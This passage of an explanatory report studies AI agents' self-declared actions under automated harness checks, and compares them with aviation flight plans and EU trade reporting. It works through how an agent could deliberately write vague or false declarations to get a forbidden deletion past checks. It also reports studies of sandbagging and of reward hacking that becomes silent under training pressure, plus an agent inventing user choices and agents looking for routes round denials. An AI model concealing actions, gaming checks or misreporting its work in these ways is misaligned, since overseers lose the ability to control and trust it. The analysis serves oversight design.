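A blocked agent may leave its task unfinished, as most agents did under the intent-visible review that Wang and colleagues tested. Qwen Code took no unauthorized actions in Yang and colleagues' reruns with the added sentence in its instructions, but only 49 percent of its tasks ended in the correct state, compared with 94 percent for Claude Code and 99 percent for Codex. Qwen Code often tried to save notes to a memory file, but the software denied these attempts.

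Delays are much shorter when software does the checking than when a person does. Each classifier check adds one exchange with a server, but an agent that has to ask a person waits until someone answers. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, described an agent that worked from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and produced three sets of code changes. One approval request at 10:15 could have stopped it for the rest of the night. According to Vorwerck, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default.

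Users who get too many requests often turn the checks off, which may be the most serious harm from false alarms because it also removes the true ones. Anthropic reports that 62 percent of Claude Code users have bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed. In a small study, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants used "Always Allow" just to dismiss the requests, and only three read them carefully.

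This habit appears in reports of actual damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80, the user had let the agent act without approval. In 31, the request for approval was uninformative. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains.

False alarms from malformed reports can also leave an overseer less time to look for problems that raise no alarm. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised a coding agent whose work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes wrong in ways that didn't show. When they missed the hidden defects, they were often highly confident.

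Finally, an agent can get the blame for a fault in its tools. Claude Code denies an action if it can't read the server's verdict, which can happen when a company's own network software cuts responses short. If the company ranks its agents by number of denials, a network fault could make a good agent look dangerous. Someone might then retrain or replace the agent without fixing the fault.

Even when a tool is broken, the agent can still be at fault for what it does next. In one session that Transluce examined, the tool for asking the user questions returned an empty answer 16 times, and each time the agent recorded a specific choice that the user had never made. Transluce rated the case severe.

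### When a false alarm costs only a retry

Nearly all of this burden comes from involving a person or stopping the work. If software instead sends a malformed report back to the agent with an error message, a false positive uses only a few seconds and a little computing. The 2 percent rate in the worked example would then be a minor problem, and there would be little reason to make the format check more lenient.

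Reviewing fewer reports also means missing some misconduct. In the invented example, if the company sends a person only the reports that still fail after retries, its queue shrinks from 20,004 flags to 101, and the number of bad actions in it falls from six to one. The company avoids 19,903 reviews but loses five chances to catch misconduct. If its reviewers are no better than Anthropic's testers, they would probably have caught fewer than one of those five on average.

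If the fault lies outside the agent, such as an overloaded host or an error in the checker's list, the agent can't fix it by rewriting its report and may repeat the same failure until it reaches a limit. A retry can also give an agent another chance to do something it shouldn't. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* described agents exceeding the task while staying within their permissions, and the paper notes that agents look for another route after a denial. A retry that only corrects "tidy" to "delete" is harmless, provided the harness checks the corrected command as strictly as it would have checked the first one.

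## Could an agent be unclear on purpose?

Honest agents give so many muddled reports that an agent with something to hide could blend in by giving one too. In AI research, "sandbagging" means deliberately performing below one's ability, usually on a test of dangerous skills. An agent sandbags on legibility when it deliberately gives an unclear report but could have given a clear one. An agent that writes "old files" because the user never said which files isn't sandbagging, and neither is a small model that can't follow the schema.

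### What an agent would gain

Suppose the user in the storage example wants only logs more than a year old deleted, but the agent also wants to delete last month's logs because they record a mistake it made. The agent can disclose the deletion by naming last month's folder. It can be unclear by leaving out the target or writing "old files". Or it can be clear but false by naming the 2024 folder while its command deletes last month's folder.

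The best option depends on how the harness treats unclear reports. In this invented example, the harness stops 95 percent of the forbidden actions that an agent discloses and 70 percent of those it describes falsely. It can't compare an unclear report with anything, so it lets the action run, refuses it or sends it to a person. An attentive person stops 80 percent of forbidden actions. A person who does no better than the testers in Anthropic's experiment stops 13.6 percent.

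| Agent's report | Unclear reports waved through | Unclear reports never execute | Attentive person reviews them | Person like Anthropic's testers reviews them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discloses | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Unclear | 100% | 0% | 20% | 86% |
| Clear and false | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |

The percentages are the chances that the forbidden deletion runs. Being unclear is by far the agent's best option if the harness allows actions with unclear reports, and its worst if the harness always blocks them. If the harness sends unclear reports to a person instead, being unclear works better for the agent than lying whenever that person stops less than 70 percent of forbidden actions, because the harness catches 70 percent of false reports. A company that sends every unclear report to a tired reviewer could therefore be giving its agents a reason to write unclear reports.

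The agent may also care about the consequences of getting caught. For a false report, its expected payoff is:

0.3 × gain from the deletion − 0.7 × penalty for getting caught

This is positive only if the penalty is less than about 43 percent of the gain. An overseer who has seen hundreds of harmless unclear reports will assume the next one is harmless too, so an unclear report probably carries a smaller penalty, which makes vagueness more attractive than the table indicates.

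It is easiest to refuse to execute an action when the report is malformed, because software can recognize malformed reports. The agent then has to choose again, so it gains little except a delay. It can still submit a vague or false report. A strict schema leaves less room for a vague target, and although the agent can still be vague in the free-text reason, it must name the action and the target first.

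The harness can remove more of the incentive by checking the command itself against the user's request, as Zhu and Wang's server does. The command names last month's folder no matter what the agent writes in its report, so an unclear report no longer gets the agent past the check.

Rejecting malformed calls doesn't help when the agent would prefer that nothing happen. If a company asks an agent to run a test that might expose a fault in the agent's own work, the agent can leave the test undone by sending a series of malformed calls. The company would need to notice the unfinished task as well as the rejected calls.

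All of this assumes an agent that has a hidden aim, knows how the harness treats reports and can choose how clearly to write.

### Whether models can control what they write

The best-known evidence on whether agents can be unclear on purpose concerns chains of thought. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* introduced CoT-Control, more than 13,000 tasks that measure controllability, a model's ability to shape its own written reasoning. Each task combines a problem from an existing benchmark with one instruction about the reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters, avoiding certain keywords or adding a given word to every sentence. The score is the share of chains of thought that follow the instruction.

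Thirteen reasoning models scored between 0.1 and 15.4 percent. They had usually understood the instruction, because many wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking it and then kept breaking it. Larger models did somewhat better. Models did worse when they reasoned for longer, and one open model's score fell more than tenfold during reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards successful answers. Telling the models that someone was monitoring them raised their scores slightly.

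OpenAI regards these low scores as good news, because a model that can't keep its reasoning in lowercase may also be unable to disguise a plan. But following a formatting instruction is only a proxy for hiding something, and the scores may reflect a shallower problem. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis, 2026) found that two open models began their reasoning with "Okay" or "Alright" almost every time, even when the instruction ruled this out. The models complied much more often when the researchers changed how the reasoning began.

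The improvement was mainly on tasks that required the model to add something or change its style. Leaving information out seems to be a separate skill, since the models that were good at it were often poor at the other tasks. It is also closer to what an agent would need to conceal something. Van Deventer and colleagues compared twelve models and found that those better at leaving out a given word were harder to monitor on some tests but not on others. Twelve models are too few for a firm conclusion, and none of the tests involved deliberate concealment.

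Controllability also varies by developer. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), a series of comments on the forum LessWrong, notes that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has stronger control over its reasoning than any current model. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because CoT-Control didn't exist yet.

We could infer little about action declarations even from a very low score. A declaration is part of the model's final output, where models readily follow the same instructions. An agent must be able to control that text to fill in the fields at all, so if it can write a specific path like "/archive/logs/2024" on request, it can also write something vague like "old files".

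Low controllability could still help an overseer indirectly. An agent might reason in its chain of thought that a vague target would attract less attention. If it can't keep that reasoning out of the text, a monitor could find the plan there and give the overseer evidence of intent, which the vague declaration alone can't provide.

### Whether they would

Researchers have shown that models can underperform on purpose when instructions or circumstances give them a reason to. Most of these experiments supply the motive. In *Propensities Please* (2026), for example, the model learns that it would be modified if it scored high on a dangerous-capability test. These results show that a model might underperform on purpose under such conditions, but not how often it does so in ordinary work.

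A model that intends to underperform doesn't always do so. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes models that wrote in their reasoning that they meant to do badly on a programming task and then produced correct code. The paper suggests that output which has to run leaves less room for deliberate failure. A declaration with strict fields might have a similar effect, but it doesn't have to work the way a program does, and nobody has tested the comparison.

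These experiments measure poor answers to test questions, so they are only indirect evidence about unclear reports. The closest evidence on declarations comes from EPISTEME, where most of the cheating agents disclosed the cheat. That is reassuring, but those agents had little reason to hide it. A company that punished every disclosure would give its agents a reason to hide cheating.

### Training against the alarm

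Google did something like this by accident. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here means reward hacking, where the model earns a high score without doing the task as intended. The run was small and wasn't part of any production model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng quotes, gives these results:

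| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Frequency of terms related to hacking | Down 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks that happened silently | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

An overseer who judged the run by the model's vocabulary would have concluded that shortcuts had become much rarer, when they had probably become more common. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and the number rose by 26 percent, in line with the features of its solutions. Unmentioned shortcuts would have risen from about 11 to 46, while mentioned ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. This calculation is rough because the features measure shortcuts indirectly.

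In a similar run where the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, the model discussed hacking about as often at the end as at the beginning, so the penalty is the likely cause. But this was one small run, and the exact figures could easily differ for another model.

The same thing could happen to declarations. If a company penalizes an agent in training whenever a report raises an alarm, the agent can avoid the penalty by behaving better or by writing better reports about the same behavior. The second is often the easier change. Here is what it could do to an alarm for vague reasons, again with invented numbers:

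| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Bad actions with a vague reason | 30% | 3% |
| Harmless actions with a vague reason | 3% | 1.5% |
| Likelihood ratio | 10 | 2 |

The alarm would miss 97 percent of bad actions instead of 70 percent, and each remaining alarm would be weaker evidence than before. The company would see far fewer alarms and might mistake this for progress.

Teaching an agent the schema is much less risky. A model that learns to write "delete" instead of "tidy" becomes easier to check, and little evidence is lost because malformed reports rarely point to misconduct. The danger comes from rewarding an agent for not looking suspicious. A company could do this by accident, for example by training a new version of its agent only on logged runs that raised no alarm. To avoid this, the company would have to keep its misconduct alarms separate from its training scores.

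### Rewarding honest admissions

Training can also push in the opposite direction. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking trained to write a confession after its main answer. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any doubts or judgment calls. A separate grader scores the confession only for honesty and completeness. The confession doesn't affect the reward for the main answer, so a model that cheated can keep its reward for cheating and earn another for admitting it.

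On tests designed to provoke misbehavior, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4 percent of cases across the tests. From OpenAI's wording, this appears to be a share of all responses, so the share of violations that went unconfessed would be higher. For example, if the model broke its instructions half the time, that share would be 8.8 percent. Almost all the failures to confess came from genuine confusion, where the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't realize it had made a mistake.

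A model could also learn to deceive the confession grader. OpenAI tested this by using a weak grader for both outputs. One task asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The grader was bad at counting, and the model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of some other length. During training, the grader became worse at detecting these violations, but the confessions became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly every violation.

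Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain this in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* by comparing odds. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of solving a programming problem honestly and a 50 percent chance of fooling the grader with a hack, so hacking earns more reward on average. In the confession, a false denial might also fool the grader half the time. But an admission is easy to write and verify, because the model can point to the hack. If the grader accepts an honest admission more than half the time, honesty earns more reward.

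In the same follow-up, Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after an improved version of the training. After training, a model that had behaved badly was more likely to name an instruction it had broken, instead of just expressing uncertainty. Training made little difference to confessions when the model had behaved well.

However, the results on the sandbagging test appeared to get worse. The model had read that a score above 50 percent would stop its deployment. In most of the apparent failures, it admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say that it had done so to stay below the limit. Barak and colleagues call these cases borderline. But the missing motive is the most important part for an overseer trying to distinguish deliberate failure from error.

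Confessions also cover only the questions in their format, whereas a chain of thought may reveal a problem that nobody anticipated. In many of the follow-up's tests, a monitor that read confessions did worse than one that read chains of thought, though confessions sometimes improved detection. Many of those tests measured whether a hint had influenced an answer, which isn't really wrongdoing that a confession would cover. However, confessions worked even when the model produced no chain of thought.

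The method doesn't transfer directly to action declarations. A confession comes after the answer and has no downside for the model, whereas a declaration comes before the action, and honestly declaring a forbidden action leads to a refusal. The agent then loses whatever it hoped to gain by acting, so it again has an incentive to hide what it plans to do. A company could still reward accurate declarations separately in training, or ask for a confession once the task is over. The confession would come too late to prevent a permanent deletion, but it could help explain why the agent's earlier report was unclear.

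### Telling "cannot" from "will not"

Sandbagging is hard to prove because it requires comparing what a model did with what it could have done, which may be unknown. The simplest approach is to ask the agent whether it was unclear on purpose, but the answer isn't reliable. When Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, asked an ordinary version of Llama 3.3 70B about its objectives and training, it falsely confessed on four of 22 yes-or-no questions, including by saying it had a hidden objective. On a different set of questions about specific bad habits, Llama falsely confessed 17.5 to 20 percent of the time, while two newer Qwen models did so no more than 2.5 percent of the time.

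Denials are no more reliable. Cooney and colleagues also trained models to behave in a hidden way and deny it, then tried four lie detectors on them. Three used the model's internal activity or the probabilities it gave to certain answers. Their median balanced accuracy was between 0.50 and 0.65, where 0.50 is chance. The fourth, another model that read the chain of thought, scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had kept only examples in which the reasoning revealed the hidden behavior.

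Psychologists have a test for people who may be faking a disability. Someone who doesn't know the answers to a set of two-option questions will get about half of them right by guessing. Someone who gets far fewer right must know the answers and be avoiding them. In *Below-Chance Blindness*, Cacioli (2026) tried this test on three small models, using questions with ten options, so guessing would get about 10 percent right. Each model answered 500 questions in each of four subjects. When the models were instructed to underperform, none of the 12 scores was significantly below 10 percent.

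Two of the models mostly ignored the instruction. The third, Llama-3-8B, complied by choosing options E and F much more often, whether or not they were correct. On physics questions where the answer was E, this raised its accuracy by about 33 percentage points. Yet two of the models scored as low as 2 or 3 percent in some subjects when Cacioli asked for the least likely answer, so they could avoid correct answers. A score far below chance would be strong evidence of knowledge, but a model can underperform on purpose without scoring that low.

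An overseer of agents has some better comparisons, since agents write many reports. The first is with the agent's reports on similar actions where little is at stake. Suppose an agent gives a vague reason for 2 of 100 routine deletions, but for 6 of 10 deletions that affect other people's files. The routine cases show that the agent can write a clear reason, but not that it chose to be vague in the others. Requests involving shared files may be more ambiguous, leaving even an honest agent with less to say. A fairer comparison would use the same wording and the same kind of command, and change only who owns the files. The test can also miss deliberate vagueness, because an agent that is vague everywhere will seem unable to be clear.

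Asking again in another format can reveal ability that the first format didn't. One of the models that Cooney and colleagues trained gave wrong answers to all but the simplest mathematics questions in English but answered normally in other languages, so someone who tested it only in English would have concluded that it was bad at mathematics. The overseer could respond to an unclear declaration by asking for a plain sentence instead of the three fields, or by explaining the fields more fully.

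But honest models are also sensitive to format, as Liu and colleagues' tests showed. If a report becomes clear in a new format, the old format was most likely the problem. Models' answers to the same question also vary by chance, so the overseer should repeat the original request a few times to see whether the new format made any difference. If the report is unreadable in every format, the cause could also be a fault in the hosting service.

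The overseer can also have a second model describe the action from the tool call's arguments (the values the agent supplied, such as the path of the folder to delete). This description doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation. If the second model writes "deletes last month's logs" where the agent wrote "old files", the arguments contained enough information for a clear report. If the second model can't describe the action either, the problem may be in the command or the schema.

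A clear description from the second model doesn't prove that the agent was hiding something, because the second model may be better at writing descriptions. The description can also be falsely reassuring, because the arguments show what the agent asked for but not why, and a model that has to supply a reason may invent an innocent one. A command that runs a script may also reveal almost nothing about what the script does.

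A fresh copy of the agent's own model would be a fairer test of ability than a stronger model. The copy has the same skills but sees only the command, so nothing from the agent's earlier work gives it a reason to be unclear. If the copy writes a clear report, the agent probably could have too, though a long and confusing task that the copy never saw may have made this harder for the agent. If the tendency to be unclear came from training, the copy will share it, and its vague report will look like a lack of ability.

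## What does aviation do with faulty flight plans?

Before most flights, airlines have to file a flight plan with fixed fields, and software checks it, much as a harness would check an agent's self-report. Eurocontrol, which coordinates air traffic across Europe, processes plans for up to 38,000 flights a day. The usual response to a faulty plan is to correct it and file it again. Air defense authorities respond very differently to an aircraft without a plan. In August 2023, one valid plan stopped all automatic processing of flight plans in the UK.

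### What a flight plan declares

Rodriguez, in *Centralized Flight Plan Management Service*, a set of Eurocontrol slides, includes a sample plan. These are its main entries:

| Field | Sample entry | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Flight rules and type | IS | Instrument flight rules, scheduled service |
| Aircraft | B738/M | Boeing 737-800, medium weight class |
| Equipment | SDGHILRWXYZ/SB1 | Codes for radios, navigation equipment and transponder |
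| Departure | EGSS1755 | London Stansted, leaving the stand at 17:55 UTC |
| Speed and height | N0439F350 | 439 knots at about 35,000 feet |
| Route | CLN P44 RATLO M197 and so on | Named points and the air routes between them |
| Destination | EDDW0058 EDDV | Bremen after 58 minutes, with Hanover as the alternative |
| Other information | DOF/190909 REG/EIGJF | The date and the aircraft's registration |

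A plan also gives the flight's callsign. The airline doesn't have to justify the flight, so a plan leaves less room for vagueness than an agent's declaration that includes a free-text reason.

An airline can file a flight plan itself or have someone else do it, but remains responsible for the plan. Eurocontrol's software reads each plan first, and Eurocontrol's staff read the difficult ones. Accepted plans go to the air traffic control units along the route, which use them to prepare for the flight and communicate with the crew. Eurocontrol also uses them to predict how busy each part of the sky will be.

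A control unit may lack a plan that the airline filed correctly, just because someone left out an address. According to Eurocontrol's *OI 25 002*, an update to its manual, the software normally sends plans only to units inside its own zone, and the filer must add most addresses outside it. LGS's *ENR 1.10 Flight Planning* (2026), the rules published by Latvia's air navigation provider, makes anyone who files directly responsible for complete addressing.

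### Accept, repair or reject

Eurocontrol's software calculates the flight's path from the plan and compares it with a database of about 29,000 navigation points, 28,300 routes and 23,000 flow restrictions. Its main error types overlap with the kinds of failed report:

| Error type | What is wrong | Closest equivalent for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | The plan breaks the required format | Malformed report |
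| Route | The route breaks the format or conflicts with the database | Malformed or incoherent report |
| Profile | The calculated path is inconsistent or breaks a restriction | Incoherent report, or a clear report of a forbidden action |
| Expanded message | The plan contradicts itself or a stored plan, or contains too little information | Incoherent or incomplete report |

The software also compares the equipment an airline declares with the airspace the flight may enter. Eurocontrol's *CPDLC check and Update to the IFPS Users Manual MAINT-2* (2025) describes one such check for flights that may enter the airspace between about 29,000 and 41,000 feet. The check concerns the code W, which airlines use to declare that an aircraft can fly with reduced vertical spacing from other traffic.

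The software accepts a flight plan (ACK), passes it to a person (MAN) or rejects it (REJ), and sends the filer the matching reply. Fintraffic, Finland's air navigation provider, explains in *Preparation of a flight plan* (2026) that a separate message arrives by email if a plan has gone to manual processing. Eurocontrol's *IFPS Users Manual* (2007) already had chapters on all three replies, and a 2026 presentation by Lalor of Eurocontrol shows that the newer flight plan format keeps them.

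According to Rodriguez's slides, which date from 2021 or later, about 1 percent of plans go to manual processing, and staff reject half of those. If the percentage refers to flights, staff would process about 380 plans and reject about 190 on a day with 38,000 flights. The total number of rejections may be higher, because the software can also reject plans automatically for some errors, and the slides give no rate for that.

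The staff can correct a plan or ignore an error. They discuss changes to the flight's path with the filer, unless the plan has a remark accepting changes in advance. When they reject a plan because of its route, they should propose an alternative route if possible. The filer must then fix the fault and resubmit the plan.

Eurocontrol accepts some flight plans despite their faults. LGS explains that if an aircraft lacks the radio equipment most flights now need, Eurocontrol may reject the plan or accept it with a comment about the radio. Eurocontrol also keeps rechecking accepted plans, because a route that was available when the airline filed may have closed since.

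The checker can also be wrong, as Althoubi found with shell commands. Eurocontrol's *OI/25-080* (2025) covers an error that occurs when one of Eurocontrol's own adjustment rules pushes the calculated path into airspace where no route exists. Staff must ignore the error and report the rule for investigation, so the airline doesn't have to change anything.

None of the three replies is a judgment of the pilot, who may not have written the plan. Eurocontrol does look for some security problems. One of its leaflets mentions flagging blacklisted operators, but that depends on who operates the flight, not on how well someone filled in the plan.

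### When a missing plan raises an alarm

An air defense identification zone is an area of airspace where a country wants to identify and locate every aircraft for national security. The United States has such zones around much of its airspace, though guidance from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, notes that there is none along the border with Canada. FAA's *National Security and Interception Procedures* sets out what an aircraft normally needs in order to enter one:

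| Requirement | What it tells the authorities |
|---|---|
| Flight plan | What the pilot intends. For visual flights, it includes the time and place of entry |
| Transponder with an assigned code | Which aircraft this is and how high it is flying |
| Two-way radio | Whatever they need to ask the pilot |
| Position report before entry | Where the pilot believes the aircraft is |

The aircraft must also depart within five minutes of the time in its plan, which makes the plan easier to match with radar. The regulations behind the manual, the FAA's *14 CFR Part 99*, have a separate rule for each of the four requirements and another for deviations from a flight plan.

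Radar provides a check that doesn't depend on the pilot, and it also reduces how much the pilot has to report. In controlled airspace, the crew of an instrument flight must normally report each designated point as they pass it, but under radar control they report only the points controllers ask about.

Air defense units monitor the traffic and decide when to send fighters. The FAA doesn't publish a rule for how many of these signs must be missing first. A fault in the plan can be enough to put an aircraft at risk of interception. According to the manual, filing a visual flight plan in the air makes an aircraft "subject to interception for positive identification" when it enters a zone. The other signs help the authorities decide whether to intercept. If the aircraft has a working radio and transponder, a controller may be able to identify it without an interception.

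Flights exempt from the flight plan requirement include those within the 48 contiguous states or Alaska that stay within 10 nautical miles of where they took off, and those below 180 knots in the Hawaii and Guam zones. These exemptions presumably spare the authorities many false alarms from small local flights.

An interception is mainly a way to get more information. The first reasons the FAA lists for one are to identify, track and inspect an aircraft. The fighters approach from behind and come only as close as they need to identify it. They can then signal that it may proceed. If the pilot doesn't follow instructions, a fighter may cross the aircraft's path to make it turn, then cross again while releasing flares. If the pilot still doesn't comply, the authorities may use force. By then, they are responding to what the pilot has done since the interception began, and the missing plan matters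 much less.

Around Washington, DC, the authorities can take an even milder first step by shining red and green lasers at an aircraft they suspect of entering restricted airspace without permission. A pilot who sees the lasers must contact air traffic control, and one who is not already in contact must turn away first. If the pilot does not comply, the aircraft may be intercepted.

These responses differ from Eurocontrol's because the aircraft is already flying. Eurocontrol usually rejects a plan while the aircraft is still on the ground, so the flight can wait. Asking an unidentified aircraft near a border for a corrected plan wouldn't stop it.

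### The UK failure of August 2023

NATS, the UK's main air traffic control provider, uses software to convert each plan from Eurocontrol into a format its older systems can read. On 28 August 2023, a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris caused this software to shut down. Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), written by a panel that the UK aviation regulator appointed, explains what happened:

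1. The airline filed the plan. Eurocontrol converted it to a European format and added waypoints, which are named points along the route.
2. NATS's software received the plan at 08:32 and looked for the point where the flight would enter UK airspace. It correctly found a waypoint called APSOV.
3. It then looked for the exit point. It dismissed the first two candidates, SITET and ETRAT, because they weren't in the airline's original plan.
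4. The third candidate was DVL, the code for Deauville in France. The original plan did contain DVL, but there it meant Devil's Lake in North Dakota, which has the same code. The software accepted the match.
5. The flight now appeared to leave the UK long before it arrived. The software treated this as a critical error and disconnected itself, to avoid sending corrupt data to controllers.
6. The backup took over, received the same plan and ran the same software. It also disconnected itself.

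The whole sequence took about 20 seconds.

The plan wasn't malformed, although press accounts disagree about this. The panel found that it fully complied with the international rules for flight plans, and NATS states in the final report of its own investigation that the message from Eurocontrol arrived in a valid format. The plan wasn't incoherent either, because each waypoint was in a sensible place along the route. The contradiction appeared only when the software matched a point in France with one in North Dakota that has the same code. The panel estimates that more than 3,000 waypoints around the world share a code with another.

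The fault was hard to trigger. NATS lists six features that the plan had to have at once, and if any one had been missing, the software would have handled the plan normally. The same service had operated before without a problem because its exact route varied from day to day. NATS (2023) states that the software had processed more than 15 million plans over five years without this situation arising.

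With both systems down, staff had to enter plans by hand. They could process about 60 an hour, compared with 800 or so for the software at busy times. NATS had four hours of stored flight data, but the data became less accurate as airlines changed their plans, so it had to restrict traffic well before the four hours were up. The two reports give this timeline:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 08:32 | Both systems shut down and manual entry begins |
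| 08:59 | Engineers on site try restarting the software |
| 11:00 | NATS limits UK traffic to 360 flights an hour |
| 11:47 | A more specialized engineer arrives after working remotely |
| 12:30 | The limit falls to 60 flights an hour |
| 12:39 | Engineers call the software's manufacturer |
| 12:58 | The manufacturer has an operator isolate the plan |
| 13:00 | The limit falls to 30 flights an hour |
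| 14:27 | Automatic processing resumes |
| 18:03 | NATS lifts the last restrictions |

Restarting the software didn't help because the problem plan was still at the front of a queue. The system that forwarded plans removed each plan from the queue only after the software had processed it. Each time the two systems reconnected, the software received the same plan and shut down again. The engineers had paused new messages, but they didn't know that the plan was waiting in a different queue. The error log recorded when the problem occurred, but not which plan had caused it.

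The regulator estimates that the failure affected more than 700,000 passengers. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Aviation regulator publishes Independent Review into August 2023 NATS Flight Planning System* breaks this down into 300,000 people with canceled flights, 95,000 with delays of more than three hours and another 300,000 with shorter delays. The panel put the total cost at about £75 million to £100 million. No safety incidents were reported as a direct result of the failure, so the shutdown did protect controllers from bad data. But even an error rate of one in 15 million is too high if a single error stops everything else.

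### Setting one plan aside

NATS told the panel that shutting down was the safest option. The software couldn't determine whether the problem affected one plan or many, so continuing to process the others might have been dangerous. It also couldn't send the plan to a person, because the error had interrupted the checks that would have removed the plan from the queue. The manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, added that the system must not lose messages, since a later message may change an earlier one.

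After what it called lengthy discussions, the panel disagreed and concluded that the design should have included a better way to handle data that would stop the system, such as quarantining it. The manufacturer's concern about lost messages doesn't rule this out, because a system could hold the problem plan and any later changes to the same flight without deleting anything. The manufacturer agreed, with hindsight, that the backup should never have received a plan that had just shut down the main system.

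Later evidence strengthened the panel's case. In June 2024, NATS tested the original 2018 version of the software and found that it would have sent this plan to a person and continued with the rest. That version had the same flaw in its search for the exit point, but it also had a separate check that would have caught the nonsensical result. The manufacturer left out that check when it rewrote the software in 2021, and NATS hadn't known the check existed.

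Two of the panel's 34 recommendations bear most directly on this problem. The panel recommended that NATS review how it assures the quality of its software, and later added that this should include checking whether suppliers test their products well enough. It also recommended that NATS review where its backups should run different software from the main system, with attention to weaknesses that both might share. NATS itself recommended clearer documentation of the forwarding system and clearer criteria for when to call a supplier.

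NATS filtered out similar plans soon after the failure and installed a permanent fix for duplicate waypoints within 21 days. The regulator said it would work with NATS to make sure the software could keep running despite unanticipated errors. Handling unanticipated errors is the more useful goal for a harness too, because its designers won't foresee every unreadable declaration.

The recovery also shows that people can isolate a bad filing without understanding it. When the operator moved the plan into a separate queue at 12:58, the engineers still didn't know why it had caused the error. They had gone more than four hours without knowing which message to remove, then needed only 19 minutes from the start of the call with the manufacturer. A harness could avoid that long delay by recording which declaration it was reading when an error occurred.

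### How well the comparison fits agents

A flight plan, like an action declaration, comes before the act, so a faulty one can go back to its author with little disruption. The harness is in an even better position than Eurocontrol because an agent can rewrite a declaration in seconds and the harness can refuse any command that passes through it. Air traffic controllers can't hold back an aircraft that has taken off, so on 28 August NATS restricted only flights that hadn't departed.

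So if an agent submits a command without a declaration and the harness refuses it, the case is closer to a rejected flight plan than to an unidentified aircraft with no plan, because nothing has happened yet. A change on the storage drive that no declared command explains is a closer match to that aircraft. It would give the overseer an actual event to investigate and good reason to do so quickly.

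Aviation can also be lenient about paperwork because it has other ways to hold people responsible. Pilots can lose their licenses, and a plan identifies the aircraft and usually the airline. The FAA can refuse an aircraft entry to US airspace or ground it, and officials may detain and interview a pilot who breaks the security rules. A company can record which model and session produced an agent's declaration, but the agent has no license or career to lose. The company therefore has to rely more on preventing harmful actions than on penalizing them afterwards.

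Independent tracking is the hardest part to reproduce. Radar shows where an aircraft is even if its pilot files nothing and turns off the transponder. A harness has something similar when it can compare files before and after a command, as EPISTEME does, but it can observe much less when a command starts a program on someone else's server. In that case, letting an agent correct an unclear declaration is still reasonable, but allowing the action while the declaration remains unclear would be like letting an aircraft fly without a plan where there is no radar.

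Aviation's experience also doesn't show whether people with something to hide file worse flight plans. Eurocontrol's figures don't separate honest airlines from dishonest ones, and the FAA's manual doesn't report how many intercepted aircraft turned out to be a threat. Without those numbers, nobody can calculate a likelihood ratio for a faulty plan. A smuggler who filed a valid route and the right equipment codes would also get an ACK.

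## What do financial regulators do with faulty trade reports?

Financial firms report trades after making them. For many contracts, both parties must report, so regulators can compare two accounts of the same trade. The accounts disagree surprisingly often, and regulators usually respond by getting the reports corrected. They rarely punish anyone, and they can do so without showing that the firm was hiding something.

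### How firms report trades in the EU

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or a share price. Suppose two banks agree on a Monday to swap interest payments on €10 million. Under the European Market Infrastructure Regulation (EMIR), each bank must report the contract by the end of Tuesday and also report any later change to it. The reports go to a trade repository, a company that checks them and passes them to the authorities. A bank can have someone else file its reports, but it remains legally responsible for them.

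A second law, the Markets in Financial Instruments Regulation (MiFIR), makes investment firms report their transactions in shares, bonds and other instruments to national regulators. The regulators run software on these reports to look for insider dealing and market manipulation.

The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) coordinates this work and publishes yearly figures on the quality of the reports. In 2025, firms reported about 9.2 billion transactions under MiFIR, according to ESMA's *2025 Report on quality and use of data* (2026). Under EMIR, 184,000 parties reported 13.8 billion new derivatives, changes and terminations, according to ESMA's slides on the report.

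### Rejection by software

The trade repository first checks the format and rejects any report that breaks the schema. On 29 April 2024, the EU introduced a new format for derivatives, with new mandatory fields. Firms had 18 months to prepare. ESMA's *2024 Report on Quality and Use of Data* (2025) gives the rejection rates:

| | First day of the new format | By early 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole files rejected | 0.23% | 0.0047% |
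| Individual records rejected | 20% | 1% to 2.5% |

Before the change, repositories had rejected an average of 1.4 percent of records, so the rate rose about fourteenfold. Banks were struggling with an unfamiliar form, as language models do, and had no new reason to hide their trades that day. Technical problems at one repository also made the rejection rate more erratic. ESMA still assessed the launch positively, although it expects a rejection rate close to zero. It also gave firms another 180 days to convert 12 million older contracts to the new format. By February 2025, only 2 percent of those contracts were still in the old format.

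When a repository rejects a faulty trade report, the trade still stands, so the authorities know less about an existing contract until the firm corrects the fault. Rejecting an agent's declaration doesn't have this drawback.

### Comparing the two parties' reports

If bank A reports a swap of €10 million and bank B reports the same swap as €100 million, both reports can pass the format check. The conflict appears only when software puts them side by side. ESMA uses three indicators to track how often the two sides fail to agree:

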